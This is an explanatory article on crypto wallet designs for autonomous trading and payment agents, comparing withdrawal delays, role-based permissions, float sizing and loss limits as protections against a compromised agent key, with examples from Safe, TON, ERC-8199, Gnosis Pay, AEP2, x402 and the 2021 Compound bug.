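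An agent that trades on short-lived price differences could not bear a withdrawal delay. In *Limits to Arbitrage in Markets with Stochastic Settlement Latency*, Hautsch, Scheuch and Voigt (2018) studied traders who buy bitcoin on one exchange and sell it on another. The price can change while they wait for the Bitcoin network to confirm the transfer, so the trade is attractive only if the price gap is large enough to cover that risk. Hautsch and colleagues estimated that the gap had to exceed 1.24% on average and that 88% of the gaps they observed were too small, so the ordinary wait for confirmations was enough to rule out most of these trades.

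A queued swap is also visible to everyone. Algithami explains that traders who see a pending transaction can profit by placing orders before and after it. They usually have seconds to do this, but a delay vault would give them a day.

The agent can protect itself by setting a minimum price, but it has to choose that price in advance. If it queues a sale of ether for 24 hours with a minimum 1% below the market price, the sale will fail more than a third of the time because the price will have fallen below the minimum. With a minimum 10% below the market price, the sale will almost always go through, but other traders can push the price down just before it executes and keep much of the difference. Delaying swaps is therefore a poor way to protect a trading agent.

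### Collateral and the length of the delay

How long a borrower can wait depends on how close the loan is to liquidation, the forced sale of its collateral. Suppose the lender's contract will sell the agent's ether if the price falls by 10%, and the agent can add collateral only after a delay. If the price follows a random walk with 60% annual volatility, it has about a 0.1% chance of falling that far within 24 hours and about a 20% chance within seven days. Crypto prices make large jumps more often than this model assumes, so the true one-day figure is probably higher.

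*Vault as a credit instrument* (2026), a paper on lending funds whose settings can change only after a timelock, recommends measuring possible losses as if the settings were frozen. An agent's owner should likewise assume that a loan can't be adjusted during the delay, and keep enough collateral to last through it. In the random-walk model, a loan that can survive a 20% price fall has less than a 1% chance of liquidation in seven days.

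That extra collateral ties up money, so putting the lender on the allowlist is usually better. The owner should still keep some of it in case the agent is offline when the price falls.

### Trading at once and withdrawing later

The simplest way to keep a trading agent fast is to let it swap tokens immediately but make withdrawals wait. In *Self-locked assets for individuals*, an investor worried about kidnapping asks Safe's forum for a wallet that would delay every transfer and settings change by several days (seven, for example) but allow immediate swaps of any size through listed contracts.

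A reply proposes a Safe with no working owner and two roles. The trader role can act immediately but only by calling listed contracts, and it probably also needs permission to approve those contracts to collect particular tokens. The admin role can do anything, but only through the Delay Modifier. Zodiac's Roles Module, a contract that checks each call against a list of permissions, enforces the difference between the roles.

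For an agent's wallet, the agent would hold the trader key and a person the admin key. Suppose the Safe contains 40,000 USDC and the delay is seven days. On Monday, the agent orders a swap of 10,000 USDC for ether on a listed exchange. The Roles Module accepts the call, and the ether is in the Safe seconds later. Five minutes after the order, a thief takes over the agent and tries to transfer the other 30,000 USDC to their own address. The module rejects the call because transfers aren't on the trader's list. If the person queues a withdrawal of 5,000 USDC with the admin key that Monday, they receive it the following Monday.

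The thief's transfer never enters the queue, so nobody has to notice or cancel it. In this respect, the trader role protects the money better than a delay on the agent's own transfers. The delay is meant to protect against theft or misuse of the admin key.

The ownerless Safe suits the investor, who fears being forced to sign, but an agent's wallet is probably better with human owners who keep their keys offline.

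ENS, the DAO that runs a naming system for Ethereum addresses, already uses a trader role with real money. A company called karpatkey manages its endowment. According to the ENS proposal *Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions*, the Roles Modifier allows karpatkey to make only the kinds of transaction that the DAO has approved. The proposal adds swaps on the exchange CoW Swap to those permissions, and the new version of the modifier can also cap spending.

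### Losing money without a withdrawal

A thief who can't withdraw the agent's money can still drain it through trades. If the trader role can buy any token, the thief can create a worthless one, offer it for sale on a listed exchange, and make the agent spend all 40,000 USDC on it. The list must therefore restrict tokens as well as contracts and recipients.

A thief can steal from a wallet even through trades in well-known tokens. Suppose the wallet accepts any price within 1% of the market, and the thief arranges to profit from the other side of every trade. If each trade loses the full 1%, the wallet has half its value left after 69 trades. At one trade per Ethereum block, this takes less than 14 minutes.

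*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a stronger check on each trade. It assumes an attacker can make the agent propose any transaction and can act on the blockchain before that transaction executes. A guard between the agent and the signing key therefore attaches conditions on the outcome, such as a minimum amount of ether the wallet must receive, and the wallet's contract checks them when the trade runs. This prevents someone from changing the price after the guard has approved the trade, but the guard relies on a price feed that is accurate only to within a stated margin.

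Small losses on each trade could still add up, so the owner also needs a limit on the total loss. The wallet could compare each trade with the market price and add up the shortfalls over 24 hours. With a limit of $400, the thief in the example could cause about $400 of losses before further trades had to wait. An honest agent's trading costs would count too, so an agent that trades hundreds of times a day would need a higher limit.

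None of these checks can detect an unwise trade made at a fair price. An agent that buys ether just before a 20% fall loses 20%, whether a thief or its own poor judgement led to the purchase.

### How large must the float be?

The trader role can't pay suppliers or websites, because those payments take money out of the wallet. The agent needs a float for these payments, and a longer delay on refills usually requires a larger float.

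Suppose an agent spends an average of $2,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $500, and each day's spending is independent of the others. Someone queues the next refill as soon as the last one arrives, so the float has to last for the length of the delay. For a 99% chance that it does, the float must start at

2,000 × D + 2.33 × 500 × √D,

where D is the delay in days. This is about $3,165 for a one-day delay and $17,080 for a seven-day delay.

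A thief who strikes just after a refill can take the whole float, so **a longer delay can raise the sum a thief can steal at once**. For the $100,000 wallet in the loss model, lengthening the delay from one day to seven raises the expected loss from about $8,000 to $21,200. Even if someone cancelled every theft from the vault during the longer delay, the thief would still get $17,080 from the float.

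Spending may not be independent from day to day. If a busy Monday always meant an equally busy week, the seven-day float would have to be seven times $3,165, or $22,155. *Shoreline* (Zhang, Zhu and Zhou, 2020) uses machine learning to estimate a suitable limit for an exchange's hot wallet from its past activity. The owner of one agent could use a much simpler method, such as taking the most the agent spent in any seven consecutive days over the past year and adding a margin.

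### Scheduled refills

The owner can keep a long delay and a small float by queueing refills in advance. With a seven-day delay, the owner queues $3,165 every day, and after the first week a refill arrives daily. Just before each refill, the agent returns whatever is left of the previous day's money to the vault, which it can do immediately because deposits aren't delayed. The float then starts each day at $3,165.

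The agent now has a 1% chance of running short each day, which adds up to about 7% over a week. Raising the daily refill to about $3,490 would bring the weekly chance back down to 1%.

But seven refills, worth about $22,000, are always in the queue, and a thief who stays unnoticed can collect them as they arrive. Over three days, the thief could take the float and three refills, a total of $12,660. Cui and colleagues make the same point about exchanges, whose hot wallets become more exposed with each refill "even when it follows policy". An owner who discovers a theft must therefore cut off the agent and cancel the pending refills.

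A float can also be too small if each refill carries some risk. *Determining an Optimal Threshold on the Online Reserves of a Bitcoin Exchange* (Jain, Felten and Goldfeder, 2016; journal version 2018) models this problem. In the model, an exchange moves any bitcoin above a ceiling from its hot wallet to a cold one, and refills the hot wallet to the ceiling when it runs out. Thieves sometimes empty the hot wallet, and each refill exposes the cold wallet's key, giving thieves a small chance to take everything there. Raising the ceiling increases the loss from each hot-wallet theft but reduces the number of refills.

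In Jain and colleagues' main example, customers deposit an average of 80 BTC an hour and withdraw 78, thieves empty the hot wallet about once every 100 hours, and each refill has a 1% chance of losing the cold wallet. The formula puts the best ceiling for the hot wallet at 113 BTC, and a simulation put it at 114. The simulation isn't a fully independent check, because Jain and colleagues used it to set one of the formula's parameters, the share of the ceiling that thieves typically find in the hot wallet. The exact ceiling matters little, since lowering it to 109 BTC reduces the final balance by only 0.2% according to the formula.

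No real exchange could survive a theft every four days, so these numbers don't show how large an agent's float should be, but the reasoning still applies. If a person signs each refill by hand, every signature gives a thief a chance to substitute a different transaction, as happened at WazirX, so fewer, larger refills may be safer. If a contract sends a fixed amount to a fixed address each day without a new signature, frequent refills add little risk, and a small float is better.

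### Agent wallets with no withdrawal delay

Some agent wallets have no vault and rely entirely on a small balance to limit losses. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a separate wallet for each agent on the TON blockchain. The agent's key controls everything in that wallet but can't access the owner's main wallet. The owner can withdraw the money or replace or disable the agent's key at any time.

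TON warns that an agent can spend its whole balance before the owner reacts, and advises owners to deposit only what they can afford to lose. The contracts are also an unaudited preview, another reason to keep the balance low. For an agent that spends $50 a week, this design seems good enough, because the owner can refill the wallet by hand and has no queue to check. An agent that spends $2,000 a day would need either frequent refills or a balance large enough to be worth stealing.

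*ERC-8199* (Kim, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, proposes a similar wallet with high-frequency traders in mind. The owner can withdraw everything at any time, and several agents can share the wallet. Kim recommends sending money to the wallet rather than giving it permission to take money from the owner's main wallet.

The draft adds two controls that TON doesn't describe. Each agent's key has a start and an end time, so an owner who can't respond at weekends could register a key that expires on Friday evening. The owner can also attach contracts that check each transaction before and after it runs. The draft doesn't include a withdrawal delay, but a developer could probably build one as a check that rejects any transfer that wasn't queued at least 24 hours earlier.

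### Delays that protect the person being paid

Some payment wallets delay withdrawals, mainly to stop the owner from taking back money owed to someone else. Gnosis Pay, for example, has a three-minute delay. When a customer pays by card, Visa gets confirmation of the payment before the money moves on the blockchain, so without a delay the customer could withdraw the money first. Gnosis Pay says the three minutes give it time to collect the payment. The card stops working while any other transaction is pending.

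Card payments skip the delay. The Roles Module lets Gnosis Pay take only one token, up to a daily limit, and send it only to its settlement address. This works like the trader role, but for card payments, and it would suit an agent that always pays the same company.

A Gnosis Pay help page also presents the delay as time for customers to cancel a suspicious transaction. Few customers could do that in three minutes. Gnosis advises customers to keep their long-term holdings and other crypto activity in a separate wallet.

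AEP2, FluxA's payment protocol for agents, uses a longer delay for the same purpose. According to the *AEP2 Whitepaper*, the agent attaches a signed mandate, like a cheque, to each request. The seller checks the mandate and delivers immediately, and a company called a settlement processor collects the money later in batches. The agent's owner could empty the wallet before then, so withdrawals have to wait, for example for 24 hours. FluxA's *Agent Debit Wallet* says the delay "protects payee rights".

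The delay does not protect an owner whose agent has been compromised. Suppose a thief takes over the agent and signs mandates that pay the whole balance to the thief's address. The mandates don't count as withdrawals, so the processor can pay them in its next batch. If the owner discovers the theft before that batch and tries to move the money to safety, the delay applies to the owner's withdrawal.

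The thief can make that wait longer. In FluxA's example, a new mandate arrives 12 hours into a 24-hour delay, and the wallet extends the delay by 24 hours. A thief who signed a one-cent mandate every few hours could keep the owner's money locked in the wallet until someone cut off the agent's key. FluxA describes an optional process that can withhold a disputed payment, but each processor decides whether to offer it. An owner should check for this process before putting much money in such a wallet.

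x402 has a similar arrangement for repeated purchases. Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement*, describe how an agent deposits money once and then signs a voucher for each request. The seller serves each request immediately and later collects many payments in one transaction. The sample code in x402's *Batch Settlement* makes the buyer wait 86,400 seconds, or 24 hours, to withdraw unspent money, and the guide tells sellers to claim what they are owed before that time is up.

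By default, the agent deposits five times the highest price of one request, so it would lock up $1.40 to buy from a seller that charges 28 cents. This exposes less of the owner's money than an AEP2 wallet that holds the agent's full balance. A thief could still make the agent open new deposits, including one with a seller the thief controls, so the wallet that funds them needs its own limit.

| Wallet | What can move without the delay | What waits | Whom the delay protects |
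|---|---|---|---|
| TON's agent wallet | Everything in it | Nothing | Nobody |
| ERC-8199 | Whatever the owner's checks allow | Nothing, unless a developer adds a delay | Nobody by default |
| Gnosis Pay | Card payments up to a daily limit | The customer's other transactions, for three minutes | Mainly Gnosis Pay |
| AEP2 | Payments under signed mandates | The owner's withdrawals, for example for 24 hours | Sellers |
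| x402 batch settlement | Payments to one seller, up to the deposit | The buyer's withdrawals, for 24 hours in the sample code | The seller |

Anyone choosing a wallet with a "withdrawal delay" should ask which transactions it delays and who can cancel them. If a compromised agent can pay a stranger without waiting, the delay won't stop a theft.

### When a delay blocks a rescue

A delay on every action can also stop people from limiting a loss. On September 29, 2021, an upgrade to Compound, an Ethereum lending project that rewards users with a token called COMP, introduced a bug that let some users claim far too many tokens. According to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*, Compound Labs founder Robert Leshner said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any change required a seven-day process. He said users could wrongly claim at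 most 280,000 COMP, then worth about $80 million.

The process included a vote and a timelock, which Blockworks says was meant to prevent anyone from rushing malicious code through. The faulty upgrade had still passed by 729,781 votes to none, and the same process now delayed the repair.

Within hours, a developer proposed suspending the rewards temporarily. Voters approved the proposal, but the developer cancelled it on October 6 because it would have broken other companies' software. On October 8, nine days after the bug appeared, a second proposal fixed it. Compound (2021) reported the following week that users had returned about 163,000 COMP and that about 200,000 were still missing. The total is well above Leshner's worst case.

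The delay accounts for only part of the nine days, because the community also had to find a fix that worked for everyone. But a pause on the first day would probably have saved many of the tokens, though with some disruption to other software. Tally, a newsletter about DAO voting, later discussed letting a small group bypass the normal process in an emergency, as the rival lender Aave does, or creating a faster vote that needs more support to pass.

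An agent's owner can solve this more easily, because nobody has to vote. Suspending the agent and sending funds to the recovery address should skip the delay, just as stricter limits do. If the agent has lent money through a project like Compound and a bug appears there, the agent should also be able to withdraw the money immediately, as long as the contract allows the money to go only to the vault.
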